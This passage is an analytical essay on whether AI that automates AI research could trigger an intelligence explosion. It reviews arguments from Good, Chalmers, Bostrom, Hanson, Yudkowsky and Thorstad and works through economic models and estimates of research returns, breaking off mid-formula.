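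These percentages are judgements about whether progress would speed up, not how fast it would be. They are conditional on AI having fully automated the work in each loop, and on neither regulation nor conflict getting in the way. The chip production loop is more likely to speed up but has the longest delays, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate it last because it needs advanced robots. They estimate that chip technology could still improve about a million-fold before reaching physical limits. That is 20 doublings, nearly as many as chip density went through between 1971 and 2014. Building more chips on Earth could provide a further gain of about 100,000-fold.

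## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The chip loop did not lead to runaway progress, largely because people still did the work that computers could not. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) considered a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. He called it an ultraintelligent machine and said that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. His three-sentence argument, with one step filled in, is as follows.

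1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The same holds for that machine and for each of its successors, so machines keep improving and leave people far behind.

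Good skips step 4, but the larger gap is in step 5. The first four steps show only that each machine can be better than the last, and a series can rise forever without passing a fixed limit. The numbers 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on never reach 2. For an explosion, each gain in ability has to yield a large enough further gain, and Good gives no reason to expect that.

Good also compares the machine with any one person, although thousands of people work on each generation of computers. A machine a little better than the best engineer would not outdo all of them together until it ran much faster or there were many copies of it. This gap is easier to close, since people can copy software.

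Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He was wrong about the date, but his argument about what would happen once the machine existed doesn't depend on it.

### The proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing step in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for systems more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for systems as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

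To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on methods that people can extend. Programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but people can't extend it in the same way because, as Chalmers remarks, better sex does not produce more intelligent children.

Chalmers needs Good's reasoning only for the last stage, from AI+ to AI++, which he proves by induction. Suppose the first AI+ system, AI₁, is 10% more intelligent than its creator, AI₀. If the ability to design intelligent systems increases in proportion to intelligence, the best system AI₁ can design is 10% more intelligent than the best AI₀ could design, which was AI₁. So AI₂ is 10% more intelligent than AI₁, AI₃ is 10% more intelligent than AI₂, and so on. Chalmers suggests counting a hundred times human intelligence as AI++, and reaching that level takes 49 generations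 at 10% each.

This argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

If every generation takes the same time, the thesis gives only proportional growth. At 10% a generation, intelligence doubles about every seven generations. To get a singularity, Chalmers adds the speed-up that Solomonoff described, in which each machine is also twice as fast as its creator. He accepts that physics rules out a literal infinity and claims only that machines might reach physical limits far above human ability.

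### How quickly the gains can shrink

Chalmers gives an example of how the thesis could fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this pattern with others. Every series starts at 1 and first gains 10%.

| Later gains | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 117 | none |
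| Each 1% smaller than the last (10%, 9.9%, 9.8%) | 2.5 | 45 | 17,300 |
| Each 5% smaller than the last (10%, 9.5%, 9.0%) | 2.2 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Each half the last (10%, 5%, 2.5%) | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 10% divided by the number of the generation (10%, 5%, 3.3%) | 1.33 | 1.56 | none |

When the gains halve, the whole process adds about a fifth to the starting level, so the future-to-past ratio never exceeds 0.21. When each gain is 5% smaller than the last, the series has a limit too, but the ratio can reach 6. And if the gains shrink by 1% each time, the limit is far above the hundredfold increase that Chalmers asks for. (He would still get his hundredfold if each gain were about 2% smaller than the last.)

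Growth in the last row has no limit, but doubling takes about 620 generations. So proving that the gains add up to infinity would not establish a noticeable explosion. The coming gains could also still be large even if their total is finite.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of exponentially shrinking gains reaches a limit. In *The Singularity*, a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers answers that his argument excludes such a series because it requires every generation to improve by at least a fixed amount. His answer is logically correct, but the argument then depends on whether real machines would meet that requirement.

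His evidence is thin. He points out that Alan Turing seems only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries still remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so the example concerns design ability, not intelligence.

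Both criticisms are sound. Chalmers says his argument may depend largely on the thesis, and he regrets that none of the commentators focused on it.

The reply also includes a parody suggested by a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. If we could train a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher, it could train even better teachers, and education would explode. This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone believes it, because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because human brains limit how much anyone can learn. Anyone who believes in the intelligence explosion has to show that designing machines is different from training teachers.

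### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers sorts the ways an explosion could fail into three groups. One group, structural obstacles, would stop ability from amplifying itself. People might already be close to the highest possible intelligence, they might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the returns might diminish as in the table. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of these obstacles. He thinks a limit close to human intelligence is the least likely, since it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached it.

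Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that explodes is not one people care about. Programming ability might amplify itself without bringing much progress in science or in making peace. Chalmers restates the whole argument in terms of particular capacities, so he no longer has to assume that intelligence is a single thing. One capacity has to amplify itself, and some capacity we care about has to rise with it, even if more slowly. If a hundredfold gain in scientific ability required a thousandfold gain in programming ability, the process would take 73 generations instead of 49.

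Chalmers uses the word "defeaters" only for things that prevent systems from using the design ability they have. Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages of energy or money. Motivational defeaters, which he thinks are the most likely, include a lack of interest in building better machines and deliberate efforts to stop it. More intelligent machines might also decline to build successors. When Chalmers discussed the question at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the American government would not block the research, for fear that a foreign power would succeed first.

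All his conclusions hold only "absent defeaters", such as wars, shortages and prohibitions. The argument is therefore about what machines could do, and a forecast would also have to account for these defeaters.

Robin Hanson, one of the commentators, makes the opposite complaint, that the conclusion is too weak to matter. He argues that IQ scores and human culture are improving anyway, and given long enough would also produce something far beyond present people. Chalmers replies that IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, which comes to 90 points in 300 years. That might amount to AI+, but it is far smaller than the gap between people and mice. The significance of any claim of this kind depends heavily on how much time it allows.

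### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) replaces the series of generations with a rate of improvement. In Thorstad's account of it, the rate at which intelligence, I, increases is

dI/dt = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one more unit. The equation is close to a definition, so it predicts nothing until someone specifies how the two quantities change as intelligence rises.

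| Optimisation power | Recalcitrance | Feedback exponent p | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 0 | Linear |
| Proportional to I | Proportional to I | 0 | Linear |
| Proportional to I | Constant | 1 | Exponential |
| Constant | Proportional to 1/I | 1 | Exponential |
| Proportional to I | Proportional to 1/I | 2 | Hyperbolic |

Bostrom uses the last row to derive an intelligence explosion. He supposes that before a system can contribute much to its own design, people improve it with roughly constant effort and its capacity doubles every 18 months. Its recalcitrance must then be falling as 1/I, as in the fourth row. Once the system contributes substantially, its effort grows with its intelligence, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

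In his worked example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. These figures come out if people keep working at the same constant rate c while the system adds effort equal to its own intelligence, so that

dI/dt = I(I + c),

and if the system's contribution at the start equals theirs. The time to infinity is then exactly as long as one doubling used to take.

Bostrom took the 18-month doubling from Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad objects that chip makers did not improve their products with constant effort, since Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He also objects that a computer with twice as many transistors is not twice as intelligent. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, which would rule out even exponential growth in Bostrom's model.

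That conclusion doesn't follow for hardware. Bloom and colleagues measured the effort needed for a given percentage improvement, whereas recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit. A unit of research added vastly more transistors to a chip in 2014 than in 1971, so the recalcitrance of chip density fell enormously. It fell only a little more slowly than Bostrom assumed, so p in his last row is about 1.8 instead of 2, which still leads to a singularity. Thorstad's point about the difference between transistors and intelligence is a much stronger objection.

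### Engelbart and the UberTool

In late 2008, Hanson had argued about many of the same questions with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly.

Hanson argued that the economy is already full of such loops. Companies that make tools use tools, including tools for making better tools, and these cycles are part of ordinary growth. Sometimes conditions favor mutual improvement among a set of tools, and they all advance quickly for a while. But these "storms" usually end soon. He wrote that no more than three in all of history have been large and sustained enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

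He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which tells investors that it will keep its tools to itself and use them to improve one another until it can dominate most industries. He then asked what it would take to believe that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real example Hanson knew was the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that their makers could use to improve the tools themselves. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and email. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson argued that this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate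 across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought the loop was different for AI because an AI that redesigns itself improves the ability it uses to do the redesigning, and he expected this to change the growth law. He called one factor "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or alters its own structure. He thought recursivity and the way early advantages build on each other explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he did not see why AIs would accumulate advantages any faster than human teams with tools.

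Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a loop can exist and still be weak. A mouse speeds up a small part of a programmer's day but leaves the programmer's brain unchanged, so the gains dwindle, as in the halving row of the table. For the same reason, his failure is little evidence about a loop in which machines do all of the work. Hanson's count of three storms also gives some support to both sides, since it means that loops of mutual improvement have changed the growth law before, though very rarely.

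Much of the debate was about whether one small team could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson's point about thousands of small insights is strongest on that question. If those insights accumulated across the whole industry, no single company would take over the world, but AI could still improve just as fast.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the strong claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds that of people by orders of magnitude. The hypothesis does not require a mathematical singularity, but he notes that most authors model it with hyperbolic growth because exponential growth is often too slow. He observes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. But progress over those twenty years would outweigh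 all earlier progress by a thousand to one. He says in a footnote that weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration, so a successful objection to the singularity hypothesis may not apply to them.

His general complaint is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. That seems fair for the claim that growth will keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude, and he cites the failed extrapolation of world population to infinity in 2026. But predicting one more doubling of something that has been doubling regularly is not extraordinary, so it needs less evidence.

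The next objection is that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and a cleverer angler faces the same depleted pond. This is the parameter β in Jones's equation. But if machines supply research effort in proportion to the level of technology they have reached, then effort rises as well, and the feedback exponent becomes

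p = 1 + λ − β.

Growth accelerates when β is smaller than λ, that is, when the returns to research, r, are above 1. Growth can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the machines' research ability improves faster than the difficulty rises. Thorstad treats it as a concession that Roodman and Davidson build diminishing research productivity into their models, but both models can still produce explosive growth.

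Suppose he is right and r is only 1/2, with no duplicated work. Then p is 0 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so there is no acceleration and no singularity. But if the first doubling takes one year, the next two take two years and four years, and technology grows eightfold in seven years. The objection therefore defeats the weaker claim only if the first doubling is slow.

Bottlenecks work similarly. If a program spends a tenth of its time on something nobody can speed up, it can never run more than ten times as fast, however fast the rest becomes. The same limit in research would keep the generation time from shrinking to zero, which rules out a singularity like Solomonoff's. Thorstad goes further, saying that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. But a bottleneck that takes up a tenth of research time would still allow up to a decade's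 research in a year, while one that takes up half would allow at most two years' worth. How much of the weaker claim holds therefore depends on the share of research time that can't be sped up.

Thorstad's most certain objection is that physical limits prevent any real machine from becoming infinitely fast or intelligent, and Chalmers agrees. Thorstad points to chips that overheat, factories that cost billions of dollars, and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Halving that width once would still fit four times as many transistors into the same area, which is two doublings. As with oil, we can't tell from a distant limit whether the next doubling will come.

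### When the score rises in a straight line

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities people have been improving. The largest chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential growth in computing power produced at best linear gains in performance. He asks his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that has risen exponentially, and says that nobody has produced a plausible one.

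Chess is a possible example, since the programs' odds against a fixed opponent rose exponentially while their Elo ratings rose linearly. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that if the argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one, so he restricts it to scales that match our intuitive judgements. That restriction doesn't settle much, because the dispute is over people's intuitions about how much cleverer a 2022 computer is.

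*Rebooting the singularity*, a paper that one of its authors posted in draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the hypothesis against recent philosophical criticisms. It describes the hypothesis as the claim that there will be a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This claim is easier to defend than the one Thorstad attacks, because progress can be rapid without accelerating or continuing for many orders of magnitude.

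This is the strongest objection to the weaker claim. If what people value about AI rises linearly while computing power keeps doubling, then ten more years of progress after the first fifty will add only 0.2 times as much value as those fifty years did.

It is less effective against a singularity. Suppose a machine's test score rises only with the logarithm of its computing power. There is no singularity if research progress depends on that score alone, but researchers also get more done when there are more of them or they work faster. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers imagines a being no cleverer than the scientists of the Manhattan Project that does in one second what hundreds of them did in five years. If research effort grows in proportion to computing power, and the returns to research stay above 1, computing power and the test score both still reach infinity in the equations.

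## Models of AI that improves AI software

Better ways of training AI can run on existing chips, without the laboratories and factories that better chips require. Several researchers have therefore modelled a feedback loop that runs through software alone. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems that get better and faster at AI research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems. The researchers use these models to study whether progress would keep speeding up without more chips or human researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this outcome self-sustaining acceleration.

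### The condition for acceleration

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance, and let C be the computing power that runs the AI researchers. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so the amount of AI labour is

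L = CA.

Putting this into Jones's equation, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

The feedback exponent is therefore p = 1 + λ − β, as in the discussion of Thorstad's objections. Growth accelerates exactly when r = λ/β, the returns to research, is above 1.

The stock of chips affects only the constant in front. With λ = 1, ten times as many chips would make every doubling of efficiency ten times as fast, but whether each doubling is shorter than the last would still depend on r.

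Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month and that no research is duplicated (λ = 1).

| r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Efficiency after 3 months | Efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1, 1.35, 1.81, 2.44, 3.28 | 5 times the start | 46 times |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 times | 4,096 times |
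| 1.5 | 1, 0.79, 0.63, 0.50, 0.40 | 18 times | infinite after 4.8 months |

Even in the first row, where progress slows from the start, the first year adds 45 times as much efficiency as all earlier research did. In the second year, efficiency grows only fourfold.

Duplicated work can reduce the acceleration without changing r. If r is 1.5 but λ is only 1/2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last instead of 79%, and the singularity comes after about nine months instead of five.

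*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the condition with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such researchers. If the next doublings take 6 and then 18 papers, the difficulty triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If they take 3 and then 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, infinitely many fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is 0.63 in the first and 1.71 in the second.

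The first doubling might take about a month because AI would suddenly add so many researchers. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025. Training a leading system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the chips that trained it could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and many millions within a few years. They guess that the extra labour would cut the doubling time to a month or two. But the first systems able to do the work might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

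### Estimating r from human research

No one has yet observed AI systems doing all of AI research, so modellers estimate r from human research. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried several methods. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its Elo gains into efficiency gains by calculating how much less computing time each version needed to match an earlier one. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on the project's shared testing platform.

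From 2013 to 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but this is reliable only when both have grown steadily for a long time. Erdil and colleagues instead chose the values of λ and β that made the whole record most probable, allowing for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish began judging positions with a small neural network. They found λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so r is 0.83, about a third of the first estimate. With these values, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency. The rest of the 55% would be temporary, because the project was young and still had easy improvements to make.

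If AI systems took over research with these exponents, progress would slow slightly. Each doubling of efficiency would take 6% longer than the last.

| Software | Period | Growth in efficiency | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | doubled every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
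| SAT solvers (which test whether logical conditions can all hold) | 1997–2018 | doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1998–2018 | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The range is a 95% interval for chess and a 90% interval for the rest. Outside chess, Erdil and colleagues had only one overall growth figure per field, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers on the subject. One figure can't determine both λ and β, so they started from a very broad range of values and narrowed it using the data. Their starting range for r ran from 0.03 to 37, with a median of 1, which pulls some of the results towards 1. For linear programming, dividing the growth rates would have given an r of 1.5.

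The highest estimate is also the least well supported. A paper on SAT solvers concluded that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this finding with the two-year doubling of Moore's law to estimate the growth in efficiency.

Better statistics don't help much if the measure of effort is wrong. When Erdil and colleagues refitted Bloom and colleagues' data on US productivity, they got an r of about 0.25, but they could not rule out that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Effort and productivity had risen together so smoothly that 67 years of data constrained the separate exponents only about as well as three independent years would. They did find evidence that testing mattered in chess, where the amount of testing fluctuated.

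### Why the estimates straddle 1

Eth and Davidson start from these figures and adjust them for AI. They raise r, perhaps twofold, because methods applied after the main training run and methods that let a system think faster both multiply the gains from better training. They think counting new capabilities, which efficiency figures miss, might double r again, so their best guess becomes 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made the past gains while their computing power was growing, and may have needed that growth to discover better algorithms.

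Each of these adjustments is a judgement, and each could change r by more than most of the estimates in the table differ from 1. The data therefore don't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down, though they do make an r as low as 0.1 or as high as 20 look unlikely.

Recent estimates of r for AI are close to 1 partly because efficiency and research effort have grown at similar rates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, which makes r 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. A 10% error in either growth rate could move r below 1, and published estimates of the growth in efficiency differ by a factor of ten.

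The estimate of r also depends on who is counted. The number of staff at a few leading companies usually grows faster than the number in the whole field, because it starts from a smaller base, so counting only those staff lowers r. Erdil and colleagues see a case for both the narrow and the broad count, but usually lack the data to choose between them.

### How much room the ceiling leaves

An r above 1 cannot last forever, because any given stock of chips has some best possible software. Once software reaches that limit, more research brings no improvement and r is zero. The simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore includes the distance to this limit. The other inputs are the initial speed-up from automating research, the starting value of r, and the diminishing returns to having many researchers work in parallel.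 The central value for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Forethought's newsletter gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one calendar year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. A year of AI progress here means the progress made in a year at recent rates, including the contribution of growing computing power.

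Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite two trends in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that let us roughly convert years of progress into doublings. The stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing power needed to train a system to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year. Together, these trends give a roughly tenfold gain each year. Three years of progress is therefore a thousandfold gain, or 10 doublings, and ten years is 33 doublings.

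The next table shows how much the ceiling matters in a simple example. The first doubling takes a month, and r starts at 1.5 and falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling.

| Distance to the ceiling | Time for the first 10 doublings | Shortest doubling | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 doublings (a million-fold) | 6.1 months | 14 days | 14 |
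| 40 doublings (a trillion-fold) | 4.9 months | 6 days | 25 |
| No ceiling | 4.4 months | none | no limit |

Progress accelerates only until r falls to 1, a third of the way to the ceiling. A ceiling of either a million-fold or a trillion-fold improvement allows three years of progress in one year. The higher ceiling brings the tenth doubling forward by only about five weeks, but by the end of the year it has allowed about 2,000 times as much improvement. As with oil, a poor estimate of the ceiling has little effect on a forecast of the next few doublings, but it would make a forecast of where the process ends badly wrong.

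The distance to the ceiling is also the input with the least evidence behind it. In a LessWrong comment, one of the authors said he had interviewed people about how software might become more efficient than the human brain and how large they guessed the gains would be. He agreed with a critic that the simulation should have used a much wider range, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they put little faith in its specific numbers.

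### Research sectors that feed one another

So far the loop has contained only software, but it could connect to the chip technology loop described earlier. Davidson, Houlden and the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek include such links in a model of the whole economy. Their paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), combines a technological loop, in which each research sector makes the others more productive, with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research and computing power.

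Software progress that would slow down on its own can accelerate if AI also does some chip research. Suppose AI does all software research, where r is 0.8, and 5% of the tasks in chip research, where r is 5. Software progress alone would slow down, since 0.8 is below 1. But if software improves by 0.8% and chips by 0.25%, AI labour grows by the sum, 1.05%. That extra labour improves software by 0.8 × 1.05 = 0.84% and chips by 5% × 5 × 1.05 = 0.26%. Both gains are 1.05 times as large as the initial ones, so progress accelerates.

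In a larger network, some mix of improvements always keeps the same proportions from one round to the next, with every improvement multiplied by the same factor. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that lists how strongly each sector responds to the others. Growth accelerates if this factor is above 1. With a single sector, the factor is r.

Economic output can also feed back into research. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues state the condition in terms of money. Growth is explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. They calculate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to chip research have diminished so little.

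Even past the threshold, output can take many decades to go to infinity if the loops are only slightly stronger than they need to be. For a single sector with λ = 1 and r = 1.05, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, and the singularity is about 31 times as far away as the first doubling. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in the other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

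Both the 13% and the six years depend on a generous assumption about how human and AI labour combine. In the Cobb-Douglas formula used, a 1% increase in AI labour always raises output by the same fraction of a per cent, however much AI labour there already is. With AI doing 13% of the tasks, output could grow without limit even if people never did more of the other 87%. If those tasks are weak links of the kind Charles Jones describes, each further 1% increase in AI labour raises output by a smaller percentage than the last.

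Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important but show that AI can overcome them if it automates new tasks fast enough. Explosive growth therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining work, which a fixed threshold of 13% does not account for. The six-year simulation does not include the bottlenecks.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the idea to improvements in AI. His reproduction number is

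R = χa/σ.

Here a is the recursive gain, which measures how strongly a rise in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after evaluation, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. If R is below 1, its effects die away.

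Burtsev measures ability on a logarithmic scale. If the whole gain reaches the next system, a corresponds to λ in Jones's equation and σ to β, so R equals r. Automated research could lose some of the gain before it reaches the next system, and the fraction χ accounts for this loss. If r is 1.5 but only half of the gain reaches the next system, R is 0.75 and the loop does not amplify itself.

The model also includes a generation time, the delay before an improvement starts to help with the next one. Extra research effort can speed up the amplification, but only up to a limit set by this delay. If R is 1.5 and the generation time is six months, a small improvement's effect can grow by at most 50% every six months.

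Burtsev uses a ceiling on ability to show how an explosion might end. Progress gets harder without limit as ability approaches the ceiling, so R eventually falls below 1. His scenarios put today's AI at 0, artificial general intelligence (AGI, or broad competence across many tasks) at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the ceiling at 1. He sets the pace of progress so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with recent surveys of experts. The peak values of R below follow from his formula.

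| Recursive gain a | Highest R on the way | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

No data yet determine the recursive gain or the shape of the ceiling, so these results are not forecasts. They do show that feedback too weak to amplify itself can still bring a large amount of progress forward, which makes the threshold at R = 1 less dramatic than it sounds. With a gain of 0.5, R never comes near 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. With a gain of 3, R rises barely above 1 and falls back well before AGI, and the second wait shrinks from 72 years to about 12.

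Fast progress is poor evidence that R is above 1. A large budget can produce fast progress without any self-amplification, and a loop with R just above 1 may look ordinary for years. Burtsev argues that researchers need to measure the gain and the growing difficulty over successive generations of AI, instead of relying on the slope of a benchmark curve.

His version for several organizations uses the same mathematics as the model of linked research sectors. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.5 from each other's. Their combined R is 1.2, so progress amplifies itself across the industry even though each laboratory's own R is below 1.

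In one of Burtsev's scenarios, research groups share their advances freely and put in 20% less effort than in his reference case. They move from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for closed laboratories working at full effort. The comparison depends on his assumption about how much the groups learn from each other.

### Efficiency in place of intelligence

The derivation of r assumed that doubling efficiency doubles research effort, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. In practice, companies also use efficiency gains to build more capable systems, so the models have to convert gains in capability into equivalent gains in efficiency. Eth and Davidson count a gain in capability as one doubling if it raises the output of AI's thinking as much as doubling efficiency would. This definition lets the equations include both kinds of gain, but it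 doesn't provide a way to measure how large a given gain in capability is.

Davidson and Houlden illustrate a million-fold gain with an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He suggests that 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, might become 30 million systems that each think 120 times as fast. The new systems would surpass the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses a typical expert. The larger number and higher speed account for a factor of 4,000. The remaining factor of 250 must account for the greater capability, and no measurement shows whether 250 is the right figure.

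The historical estimates of r are even further from measuring intelligence, because they track the resources needed to train or run a system, which can fall a great deal without any system doing something new. The estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning track the computing power or data needed to *train* a system to a fixed standard, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computing power each one needs. The other three do track the resources needed to run a program, but each kind of program does only one narrow job.

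Tadepalli objects to treating quality and quantity as interchangeable. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and replaces the single quantity A with two, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks.

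In this model, efficiency and capability cannot make up for each other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, so the returns on efficiency and the returns on capability must each exceed 1. The returns on capability depend on how severely the remaining human tasks limit research. Under Tadepalli's central assumption, halving the share of tasks that need people allows almost six times as much research when computing power is unlimited.

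Using recent data, Tadepalli finds that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli does not regard this figure as the probability of an explosion.

Tadepalli's model still treats quality as interchangeable with quantity within each task, so an AI system with better judgement than any person about which research to pursue counts only as a more efficient one. The model also assumes that people do some tasks at every level of technology, whereas Eth and Davidson start from the point when people have none left to do. Like the simple equation for r, it leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

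## Limits on the speed of self-improvement

A million automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas on, and many tests would have to wait for the results of earlier ones. People might also have to keep doing part of the work. Some limits would only slow progress, while others would stop it from accelerating or rule out a singularity. The difference matters because progress that never accelerates can still outweigh all earlier progress.

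### Computing power for experiments

Suppose a company's chips can run 100 tests a month and its researchers think of 100 ideas a month worth testing. Ten times as many researchers would produce 1,000 ideas, but if every idea needs its own test, they could still test only 100. Labour and computing power are then complements, so more of one is little use without more of the other. But the extra researchers may work out beforehand which ideas are most promising, or design one test that covers ten ideas. To the extent that they can, labour and computing power are substitutes.

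Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (unrelated to the σ in Burtsev's formula). Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. A standard formula for research effort F is

F = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

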